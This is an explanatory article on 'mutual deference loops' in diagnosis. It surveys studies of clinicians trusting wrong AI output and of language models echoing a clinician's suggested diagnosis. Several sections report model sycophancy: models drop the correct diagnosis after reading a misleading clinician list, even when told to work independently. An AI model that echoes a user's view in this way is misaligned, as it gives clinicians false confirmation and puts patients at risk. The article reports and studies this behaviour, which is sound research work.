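# Mutual deference between clinicians and AI in diagnosis

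## What is a mutual deference loop in diagnosis?

A mutual deference loop arises when a clinician and an AI system defer to each other in the same case: the clinician's opinion shapes the AI's output, and that output then strengthens the clinician's confidence in the same opinion. Doctors increasingly use software when making diagnoses. Some programs mark suspicious areas on scans, while large language models (LLMs), AI systems that read and write text, can comment on a whole case. Clinicians tend to accept the output of diagnostic software even when it is wrong, and LLMs tend to return the diagnosis that a clinician has suggested to them. "Mutual deference loop" is not an established technical term.

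In an invented example, a 58-year-old man arrives in an emergency department with sudden chest pain and shortness of breath. The doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a clot lodged in an artery of the lung. She types his findings and her suspicion into a language model and asks for its assessment. The model returns a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings. It ranks pulmonary embolism first, with sensible reasons, and lists aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, fifth. If she had left out her suspicion, the model would have ranked dissection first. More confident now, she orders only a blood test for clotting and a scan of the lung arteries. The blood test comes back raised, as it often does in both conditions, and she starts a blood thinner while he waits for the scan. He actually has a dissection, which the blood thinner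 makes more dangerous.

### The case step by step

The problem starts before the doctor opens the model, when she settles on embolism early and gives that first idea too much weight. Psychologists call this habit anchoring, and people anchor on other people's opinions as well as their own. First diagnoses are unreliable anchors. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* that mismatches between admission and discharge diagnoses are common and are associated with worse outcomes.

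Then she tells the model what she thinks, which is ordinary behaviour. In the interviews behind *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany typically described forming their own view first and then using a language model to verify or challenge it. Several used it for reassurance. One, who was confident of staying in charge, said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." The doctor in the invented case might well say the same.

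Her suspicion changes the answer she gets, and two terms describe this effect. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view whether or not it is correct. Content steering, a term from Lopez and colleagues, is the reappearance of a clinician's diagnoses or plans in a model's answer, beyond what the model produces when it works alone. The clinician can discount agreement that the model states openly, but if embolism appears at the top of what looks like a fresh analysis, she can't tell that her suspicion may have influenced it. Lopez and colleagues found steering in their experiments even though the models were told to analyse each case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

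The definition includes the words "beyond what the model produces when it works alone" because a model can agree with a clinician without being influenced. Embolism belongs on any sensible list for this patient, so a model might name it without seeing the clinician's opinion. Lopez and colleagues therefore gave each model a case with no clinician's opinion attached, then the same case with a clinician's differential and proposed next steps, and ran each version 20 times. They counted only the increase in overlap with the clinician's opinion from the first version to the second as steering. The echo rate applies the same logic to a single diagnosis. It is the share of cases in which the model returns the clinician's diagnosis because it was shown that diagnosis. If a model names embolism first in 60 of 100 cases when working alone, and in 85 of the same cases after reading that the clinician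 suspects it, the echo rate is roughly 25%, the difference between the two.

Steering can also help. Every model configuration in that study included the right diagnosis more often when the clinician's list contained it than when working alone, though most did worse when the list lacked it. A loop can likewise strengthen a correct opinion, and it does harm when the initial opinion is wrong.

In the emergency department, the doctor reads the list as a second opinion. She is prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. In a brief, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may scrutinise an output less thoroughly when it reinforces what they already suspect. When the AI agrees with her, her confidence also rises. In the pilot study *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general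 practitioners judged skin lesions before and after seeing fictitious AI advice. When the advice was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7. Those averages combine doctors whom the advice contradicted with doctors whom it confirmed, so they are only weak evidence that agreement raises confidence.

The doctor then shows automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion instead of checking for oneself. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* defines two kinds of error that result. Commission means following incorrect advice, and omission means failing to act because the system gave no prompt. The doctor makes both errors when she starts a blood thinner for a clot that is not there and never orders a scan of the aorta, which the model had placed far down its list. Both kinds also occur in experiments. Participants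 in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* acted on false alerts, and when the software failed to raise an alert, they missed more prescribing errors than people who had no software. High workload and time pressure make automation bias more likely, and both are common in emergency departments.

Deciding whether a case like this is a loop takes two comparisons. The first is between the model's list and the one it would have produced if the doctor had not mentioned her suspicion. If the model would have ranked embolism first anyway, it made the mistake independently. The second is between what the doctor did and what she would have done without the model. If she would have ordered the same tests and felt just as sure, the echo was harmless. Lopez and colleagues made the first comparison but state that they did not measure how the model's output feeds back into human decisions.

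### Image-reading software and the independent read

Much of the older evidence on how clinicians respond to AI comes from computer-aided detection or diagnosis (CAD), software that marks or scores suspected disease, usually on medical images. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats detection and diagnosis software as separate product classes. Its guidance on detection software, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), describes systems that draw the clinician's attention to parts of an image that may reveal an abnormality. These systems combine measurements and features extracted from the patient's radiological data, and their inputs do not include the clinician's opinion.

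Sensitivity and specificity measure how well such software, or a human reader, performs. Sensitivity is the probability of a positive result in patients who have the disease, and specificity is the probability of a negative result in patients who do not. If 100 people with breast cancer and 900 without it have a mammogram, a reader who flags 90 of the cancers and clears 810 of the healthy people has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. That reader also sends 90 healthy people for further tests, so half of the people flagged do not have cancer. Automation bias can lower either measure. Specificity falls when readers act on the software's false marks, and sensitivity falls when they pass over cancers that the software left unmarked.

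The FDA guidance also distinguishes two ways of using detection software. With a second-reader device, the clinician interprets the image as usual before displaying the software's marks. With a concurrent device, the marks are available at any time during the reading. The second-reader arrangement gives an independent read, which is an assessment recorded before its author, human or AI, has seen the other's opinion. When a study has the same reader judge the same images twice, the guidance also recommends at least four weeks between sessions, so that the reader's memory of the first opinion does not influence the second.

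Workflows that use language models can be sorted the same way. In a clinician-first workflow, the clinician commits to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output. In an AI-first workflow, the clinician sees the AI's output before committing. In a parallel workflow, the clinician and the AI each reach a diagnosis without seeing the other's, and someone then compares the two. A clinician-first workflow protects only the independence of the clinician's diagnosis. If she commits to embolism and then pastes that conclusion into the prompt, as the doctor in the invented case did, the model's opinion is not independent of hers.

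### Three errors

*AI and XAI Second Opinion* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for the mistakes that a physician and an AI can make together, as part of a debate in medical ethics over whether AI can stand in for a second doctor. In the framework, "conflict" means that the AI disagrees with the clinician and "confirmation" means that it agrees, while "true" means that the AI is right and "false" means that it is wrong.

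| Error | Clinician at first | AI | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True conflict | Wrong | Right | A doctor diagnoses a pulled muscle, the AI ranks a heart attack first, and she sends the patient home. |
| False conflict | Right | Wrong | A dermatologist correctly calls a mole harmless, the AI labels it melanoma, and he changes his diagnosis. |
| False confirmation | Wrong | Wrong | A doctor suspects an embolism, the AI ranks it first, and she keeps it while the patient has a dissection. |

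The framework builds on a two-by-two table in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?* by Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, who called the shared mistake the worst case because decision makers do not detect the problem. Their account of how people reason in complex decisions explains why. A decision maker quickly forms a first picture of the situation and tends to keep it as long as new information fits. Information that clashes with the picture prompts slower, more careful thinking. In both kinds of conflict, the AI's answer clashes with the doctor's picture, so she knows there is something to resolve, though she may resolve it badly. In a false confirmation, the AI agrees with her wrong diagnosis, so she gets no such signal to reconsider it.

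Physicians' own remarks fit this account. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, Rosenbacke (2025) had eleven physicians judge ten children's risk of recurrent ear infections, first alone, then with AI advice, then with an explanation of the advice. When the AI backed a wrong judgement, the physicians accepted its support without questioning it, and the explanation made them reconsider in only one of 48 cases. "I don't change anything where I was right from the beginning," one of them said. The experiment shows that physicians making this error believe they are right, but it cannot show how common the error is in practice, because it involved only eleven physicians and Rosenbacke had set the AI to be wrong in 40% of cases.

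Clinicians sometimes correct a wrong diagnosis even when the AI is also wrong. In a reply to a comment by Rosenbacke and two co-authors, Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) counted how often this happened among 109 clinicians who diagnosed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with and without an AI that explained its advice. Clinician and AI were both wrong at first in 150 diagnoses, and in 19 of those the clinician changed to the right answer. The explanations may have revealed the AI's mistake. But the clinicians made their repeated diagnoses at least two weeks apart, and some may have judged the lesion differently the second time. Wies and colleagues also added a fourth error, true confirmation, in which both are right and the clinician then switches to a wrong diagnosis. A lung cancer study, *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, has since adopted the four-error scheme.

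False confirmation is also hard to detect afterwards. A false conflict shows up as a diagnosis that changed from right to wrong, provided someone wrote down the first one. In a false confirmation, the clinician would have been wrong alone and the diagnosis stays the same, so a study that compares accuracy with and without AI shows no change. But the patient loses the chance that a second opinion would have caught the mistake, because the AI's agreement gives the clinician a reason to stop looking.

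### Where the loop can close

A false confirmation can happen without a loop. The melanoma software worked from the lesions and had no access to the clinicians' opinions, yet it shared 150 of their mistakes. Wies and colleagues describe the clinicians' and the AI's correctness as independent because the clinicians gave their first diagnosis without AI advice. This rules out influence, but both could still have found the same lesions difficult, and the paper's counts suggest they often did. The clinicians' first diagnoses were wrong in 150 of the 296 diagnoses the AI got wrong (about half), compared with 359 of the 1,212 it got right (about 30%).

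An AI can also agree with a physician because it is echoing her. When Rosenbacke and his co-authors estimated how often a physician and an AI would both be wrong, they assumed that each decides "blind", without knowing the other's diagnosis. An image-only system does decide blind, whether or not the physician does, but a language model that has read her suspected diagnosis does not. Its agreement may partly reflect her own opinion.

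So a clinician can defer to CAD software that receives only the image, but the software cannot defer to the clinician, and only half of the loop exists. Suppose the hospital runs detection software on the chest CT of the man with chest pain. The FDA's examples include a program that marks filling defects, the gaps in the contrast dye that a clot can leave. The doctor's belief that he has an embolism cannot make that program mark a defect. The program may still mislead her by marking something that is not a clot. An unmarked scan may also mislead her, because the program looks only for filling defects and does not check his aorta.

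A full loop requires a route by which the clinician's opinion reaches the system. The most direct route is a chat. Another is a note. If a triage nurse writes "probable embolism" in the record and a model later summarises that record for the doctor, the suspicion reaches the model without anyone typing it into a prompt. Orders can also reveal the clinician's opinion, since a scan request usually gives the reason for the scan, and ordering a test at all shows what the clinician was worried about. The slowest route is through training labels, the answers from which a system learns. If those labels are diagnoses that clinicians recorded, the clinicians' habits can return as predictions for later patients. Even an image-only system can inherit mistakes in this way, although it has no access to the current doctor's opinion of the patient.

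The kind of data a system interprets therefore does not determine whether it can defer to a clinician. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tests language models on image-based and text-based cases, adds a wrong diagnosis to the prompt, and counts how often a model that answered correctly under neutral wording switches to the wrong one. That test would be impossible on software that accepts only images. But if a hospital connects such software to the text of the scan request, a diagnosis suggested there could influence its reading.

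## How often do clinicians follow AI output that is wrong?

Results vary widely between experiments. In one, wrong suggestions left even veteran radiologists correct less than half the time. In another, primary care physicians did about as well with wrong advice as with none. In a third, radiologists gave too little weight to an AI that was more accurate than most of them. Much of the variation comes from experimental design, including how often the AI erred, how hard the cases were and what the researchers compared the misled clinicians with.

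### Wrong suggestions in image reading

In a 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard code that helps doctors decide what a patient needs next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI, but the researchers had supplied it. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

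RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy was 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among the moderately experienced and 45.5% among the very experienced, who averaged more than 15 years of experience. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made the breast look more suspicious than it was.

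Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how these radiologists would have scored alone. Suppose a radiologist would read 65% of such mammograms correctly unaided, 80% with correct suggestions and 20% with wrong ones. The gap between correct and wrong suggestions is 60 points, but the wrong ones lowered her unaided score by only 45. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, adds that the suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a far higher error rate than that of software in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. He takes the experiment as proof that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not as an estimate of how much such advice harms routine screening.

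AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 experiment that Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues published in *Radiology*. Ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious regions. In 14 of the 60 cases, the tool had failed to mark a cancer. Errors of omission rose on those cases, as the median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it, or from about ten of the 14 cancers to between five and six.

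The readers' gaze changed too. When the tool had missed a cancer, they made 0.44 fixations per second, compared with 0.47 when reading alone, and the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Chen and colleagues consider this consistent with automation bias. But changes of only a few per cent seem too small to explain why readers missed almost half the cancers they had been finding. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the tool hadn't marked it.

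Everyone read the cases unaided first, so any other change during those six weeks could be mistaken for an effect of the AI. But Sánchez notes that the readers' gaze changed only when the prompts were incorrect, and a general decline in attention would not produce that pattern. He still treats the result as preliminary because it comes from ten readers and a set of cases in which the researchers deliberately included many of the tool's errors.

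Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, studied false alarms. Software that searches brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in artery walls, sometimes marks a harmless loop or branch instead. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, once with a commercial program and once without, at least four weeks apart. The program had put at least one false mark on ten of the scans. When the radiologists had the program, they looked at its marks before the original images, an AI-first workflow.

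Three of the nine readers had a year or less of experience in reading brain scans. Without the program, they rated the falsely marked spots "certainly not" aneurysms 19 times out of 30. When they could see the false marks, they did so only seven times, and they recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of nine. Among the moderately experienced readers, "certainly not" ratings fell from 18 to 14, a change small enough to be due to chance, and among the very experienced they stayed at 19.

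The beginners also gained the most from the software. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100% while their specificity dropped from 81% to 66%, though with so few readers the drop could be due to chance. Following the program was therefore a fairly good policy for beginners on this set of scans, but it was worse for the patients with false marks. Some radiologists might also follow a mark without believing it. Two told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up the AI's positive findings even when they doubted there was an aneurysm.

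### Wrong advice from language models

Checking a language model's diagnosis and reasons can take as much thought as making the diagnosis, whereas a mark on a scan points to one place that the reader can inspect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors trained to use language models would catch the models' mistakes. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

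Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive the model's recommendations unaltered and the other half to receive recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know the group assignments then scored the answers for the quality of the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps.

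The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the difference in scores on the cases with errors was about 28 points, twice the average across all six.

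No group worked without the model, so part of that gap reflects the good advice that the misled group didn't get, as in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram study. Sánchez points out that every participant had taken the course, so the trial also can't show whether it helped, only that 20 hours of training did not prevent the effect.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, counted how often doctors' final diagnoses matched a wrong one from GPT-4. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some radiologists worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's advice, including its natural mistakes, in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw a single best guess gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model in 25% to 31% of the cases it got wrong, depending on whether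 the explanation was sound. Those who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses gave the same wrong diagnosis as the one at the top in 63% to 80% of such cases.

A match does not prove that the radiologist followed the model, since the same scan may have misled both. The comparison between formats is also weak, because the model got five cases wrong when giving a single answer and seven when giving a list. But the difference is large, and the doctor in the invented chest pain case received a ranked list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, so physicians think less about what it leaves out.

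### Clinicians who resist the AI, or underuse it

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, reported a more reassuring result for doctors, who were about as accurate when the AI was wrong as they were without it. The researchers showed 153 primary care physicians 12 photographs of skin disease each and asked for up to three diagnoses in their own words, with and without an AI that was right about 79% of the time. With the AI, the share of correct first diagnoses rose by 21.5 percentage points. *Nature Medicine* published the final paper in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI.

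Less experienced people did worse. The researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. They also asked 623 lay people to tell melanomas from ordinary moles, an easier task because there were only two possible answers. When the AI was wrong, the lay people's accuracy fell by between 14.6 and 21.1 percentage points, depending on the type of explanation that came with its answer.

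However, the physicians had little accuracy to lose, because working alone they ranked the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. For example, a physician might mistake a photograph of pityriasis rosea, a harmless rash, for ringworm, then change her answer to Lyme disease because the AI suggests it. She has followed wrong advice, but her accuracy stays the same because her first answer was also wrong. The result therefore shows that wrong advice did little measurable damage to the physicians' accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that they ignored the advice.

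Students may have been labelled "deferential" more often than physicians partly because their diagnostic skills were weaker. Xu and colleagues applied the label to participants who gave correct answers only when the AI was also correct. That would include someone who weighs each suggestion carefully but can't recognise these diseases unaided. Deferential physicians also scored lower than other physicians before they saw any advice.

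Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists trusted an AI too little. They asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, sometimes showing them an AI's estimates. Because most of these conditions have no definitive test, the researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own towards them, closing the average gap by 18.3%, but their accuracy did not improve on average.

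Agarwal and colleagues measured how much weight the radiologists gave the AI by comparing them with an ideal reasoner who combines evidence by the rules of probability. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's estimate should multiply those odds by eight. The odds become 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If she gives the AI's evidence only half its proper weight, she multiplies the odds by the square root of eight, about 2.8, and gets 41%. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting "automation neglect". In the model that best fitted their data, radiologists underweighted the AI and also treated its estimate as independent of their own reading.

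They use "automation bias" for the opposite mistake of giving the AI too much weight relative to one's own information. This is narrower than the usual meaning of accepting a suggestion without checking it. A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight on average can still make a mistake because of it. In this experiment, the AI's estimates helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent. They did harm when the AI was unsure, or when the radiologist had been confident, before seeing them, that nothing was wrong.

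Physicians may also fail to use good advice from language models. Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using conventional resources, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not examine why the physicians gained so little. They may have prompted the model badly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

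### What could reconcile the results

The experiments differ in how often the AI was wrong, where its errors came from and what the researchers used as a comparison.

| Experiment | Cases with wrong AI output | Origin of the errors | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of the last 40 | Researchers' own suggestions | Other mammograms, with correct suggestions |
| Chen and colleagues, in AuntMinnie | 28 of 60 | Commercial tool | The same cases, read unaided |
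| Kim and colleagues | 10 of 20 | Commercial program | The same scans, read unaided |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 | Errors planted in a real model's advice | The same cases, with unaltered advice |
| Xu and colleagues, physicians | About 2.5 of 12 | Natural errors of a trained model | The physicians' unaided diagnoses |

An AI tends to fail on cases that people also find hard, so clinicians' errors when the AI is wrong may come from the difficulty of the case rather than from overreliance. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), clinicians were much less accurate when the AI was wrong than when it was right. However, their accuracy with a wrong AI was close to that of clinicians who had no AI, and the paper acknowledges that the AI's errors may have fallen on harder cases.

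Researchers can separate the effect of wrong advice from the difficulty of the case by giving the same case to some readers with correct advice and to others with wrong advice, as Qazi and colleagues did. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a chest X-ray experiment from 2026, always showed each image with the same right or wrong recommendation and lists this as a limitation. Comparing aided and unaided readings of the same case, as in the mammography and aneurysm experiments, also controls for difficulty.

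Wrong AI output hurt beginners more than experts in experiments by Dratsch and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues. A 2026 review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports Xu's explanation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while non-experts use the AI's explanation to form an opinion. If so, expertise protects best when the AI's wrong answer differs from the clinician's diagnosis. In a mutual deference loop, the AI repeats the clinician's own wrong answer, so the check would not catch it.

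The same review reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. This could explain why very experienced radiologists ignored false aneurysm marks but became much less accurate when given wrong BI-RADS categories. A radiologist can look at a marked artery and see a harmless loop, but a BI-RADS category summarises a judgement about the whole image, so a suggestion one step too high may look reasonable. People also follow wrong advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

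Studies that plant many AI errors can overstate how many errors clinicians would follow in practice and understate the share they would follow. An AI that errs in 2% of 1,000 cases gives clinicians 20 chances to follow a wrong answer, whereas one that errs in 30%, as in Dratsch and colleagues' test, gives them 300. But clinicians may trust a more reliable AI more and so follow a larger share of its errors. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants underweighted AI advice, as Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists did, but gave it more weight the more accurate they believed it to be.

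Trust can also fall during an experiment. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 94 student and qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, with an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. The participants reported less trust at the end than at the start. But distrust does not fully explain why clinicians underweight AI output. Agarwal and colleagues showed their radiologists data on the AI's performance and 50 examples of its output. The radiologists still underweighted it, although only 16% of those who answered a survey afterwards thought it inaccurate. The form of the output may have mattered, because a radiologist can move part of the way towards a probability but has to accept or reject a suggested category.

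Readers seem more likely to follow an AI tool when it fails to mark an abnormality than when it marks something falsely. In Chen and colleagues' mammography experiment, the tool's false marks did not make readers more likely to call healthy women back for tests. Specificity on the mammograms with false marks rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it. Some marks may even have reassured readers, because the tool displayed regions with suspicion scores as low as 10 out of 100. On one normal mammogram, it showed three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on that mammogram without the tool, but only two did so with it.

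False marks did mislead the beginners in the aneurysm experiment, so the pattern depends on the reader and probably on how many false marks a tool usually produces. Many of Kim and colleagues' readers said they assumed a commercial product would be tuned to catch nearly everything, and they worried little about aneurysms it might overlook. This helps explain the danger of missing marks, which, unlike false ones, give the reader no place to check and no reason to look again.

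### Agreement in a working hospital

Hospital records show a similar asymmetry between positive and negative results, though they are harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 389 radiologists in one US health system who read 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists agreed with the hospital's AI 97% of the time when it reported no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one.

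Radiologists and AI can agree on most negative scans even if the radiologists do not defer to the AI. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot, and the AI finds 88 of the clots and correctly clears 774 of the 900 other patients, matching the average rates that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues quote for such software. The AI then reports no clot in 786 patients and is right about 774 of them, or 98%. A perfect radiologist would agree with 98% of these negative results without seeing them. To find out how often radiologists followed a wrong result, researchers would need to know which patients really had clots, in addition to the agreement rates.

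In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings, and by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them as carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues accept that their data fit both explanations. Even after years of use, some radiologists rejected about half of the flags and others almost none. The researchers found no clear link between experience and agreement, unlike in the mammography and aneurysm experiments, but agreeing with an AI that is usually right is different from agreeing with its errors.

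### Do explanations make clinicians more careful?

Developers often attach explanations to AI output so that clinicians can spot bad reasoning. Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. McKnight's Senior Living reports that they showed 457 clinicians written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Each clinician judged two cases without AI as a baseline, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with systematically biased predictions. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions and 231 did not.

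In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Patient Safety Learning, 2023), standard predictions with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over a baseline without AI, and biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. The study could therefore compare biased advice with no advice, a comparison that Dratsch and colleagues and Qazi and colleagues could not make.

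The explanations did not prevent that loss, even when they exposed the model's mistake. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that some explanations showed the AI had based its prediction on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinician still had to notice that the information was irrelevant and discount the prediction.

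Fluent explanations can increase reliance on AI among people who can't check them. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, lay people's accuracy rose by 8.6 points when they saw a correct prediction with no explanation and by 13.4 points when a language model explained it. When the prediction was wrong, their accuracy fell by 14.6 points without an explanation and by 21.1 with one. Physicians' accuracy instead rose more with the bare prediction (25.8 points) than with the language model's explanations (17.7 points), but Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes that this difference was not statistically significant.

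The language model's explanations improved the match between physicians' confidence and their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This could matter for false confirmation, where a clinician becomes surer of a wrong diagnosis. But the benefit may depend on when physicians see the explanations, since those who saw them before making their own diagnosis tended to defer more.

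Spitzer and colleagues report the most favourable result for explanations. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single best guess. Part of this may come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it gave its reasoning and 75% when it gave a single answer. The advantage held when the researchers adjusted for the correctness of the advice. It disappeared when they looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, though that left fewer cases in which the format could make a difference.

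When the model was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning matched its diagnosis 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw only its best guess.

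## How often do models repeat what the clinician suggests?

Most language models change their diagnostic answers after seeing a clinician's opinion, but some change far more than others. When Lopez and colleagues showed models a clinician's list that lacked the right diagnosis, GPT-4o left it out of its own list about 30 percentage points more often than when it worked alone. Gemini 3 Pro, set to reason at length, did as well as it did alone. In other experiments, models gave in to users anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time. These experiments tested different models and counted different things as giving in, from repeating a suggested diagnosis to prescribing an unnecessary drug.

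### Sixty-one cases, run three ways

Lopez and colleagues built their test from the Case Records of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which specialists work through a difficult case. They took 78 cases published between January 2024 and January 2026 and dropped 17, mainly because a reader could not reach the diagnosis from the opening description. They ended each of the remaining 61 before the specialists' discussion, so the models received the history, laboratory results and descriptions of scans, but no one's opinion about the diagnosis.

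The clinician's opinion came from the rest of the article. A medical student listed the diagnoses that the specialists had considered, including the correct one, and the tests and consultations that led to it. An experienced clinician then checked the lists. To make a misleading version, the researchers deleted only the correct diagnosis and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced clinician might choose after missing it. Like the doctor in the invented chest pain case, this imaginary clinician never mentions the right diagnosis, but she doesn't argue for any particular wrong one either.

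The eight models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Qwen. The researchers varied how much several of them reasoned before answering, which produced 21 variants. Each variant answered every case 20 times from the description alone, 20 times with the expert opinion attached and 20 times with the misleading one, for a total of 3,660 answers per variant. Each answer ranked three to seven diagnoses and listed next steps. Another model, GPT-5.1, counted the items that matched the clinician's, and a clinician who checked its work found few mistakes.

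### What the clinician's list changed

The median variant named at least three of the expert's diagnoses in 65.8% of its answers when given only the description, and in 93.5% after reading the expert's list. Only the increase of 27.7 percentage points counts as steering. The share of answers with at least three of the expert's next steps rose more, from 20.3% to 53.8%.

The variants differed widely. The average share of the expert's diagnoses that appeared in an answer rose by 10.6 points for Gemini 3 Pro at its low reasoning setting and by 48.5 points for the non-reasoning version of Qwen3. For next steps, the increase ranged from 7.2 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 53.0 for GPT-4o. Lopez and colleagues saw similar shifts when they gave opinions written by practising clinicians to GPT-4o.

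Expert input raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. This doesn't show that the models reasoned better, because the correct diagnosis was on the list they had been given, and copying that list would also have raised the share. Lopez and colleagues accept that they can't tell how much of the gain came from copying.

The misleading list is a cleaner test because it contains no correct diagnosis to copy. It lowered inclusion of the correct diagnosis by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 variants. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, Llama 3.3 lost 17.2 and Qwen3 without reasoning lost 11.7, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting gained 0.2, which was not statistically significant. The misleading clinician never said that the correct diagnosis was wrong, so the loss may come partly from limited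 space, since a model that can list only seven diagnoses and includes the clinician's five has room for only two of its own.

Some models seemed to lose fewer points when they reasoned more. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points with reasoning switched off and between 1.7 and 4.4 at its higher reasoning settings, and Qwen3 lost 11.7 points without reasoning and 3.9 with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no such pattern, losing between 1.6 and 4.9 points however much it reasoned.

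The 5.4-point average depends on which variants the researchers included. It may be too low because eight of the 21 variants come from two Claude models, while GPT-4o and Llama, which did worst, have only one each. Some models may also have been trained on these published cases, which could lower the average further because a model that has memorized the answer is harder to mislead.

### Harmful next steps

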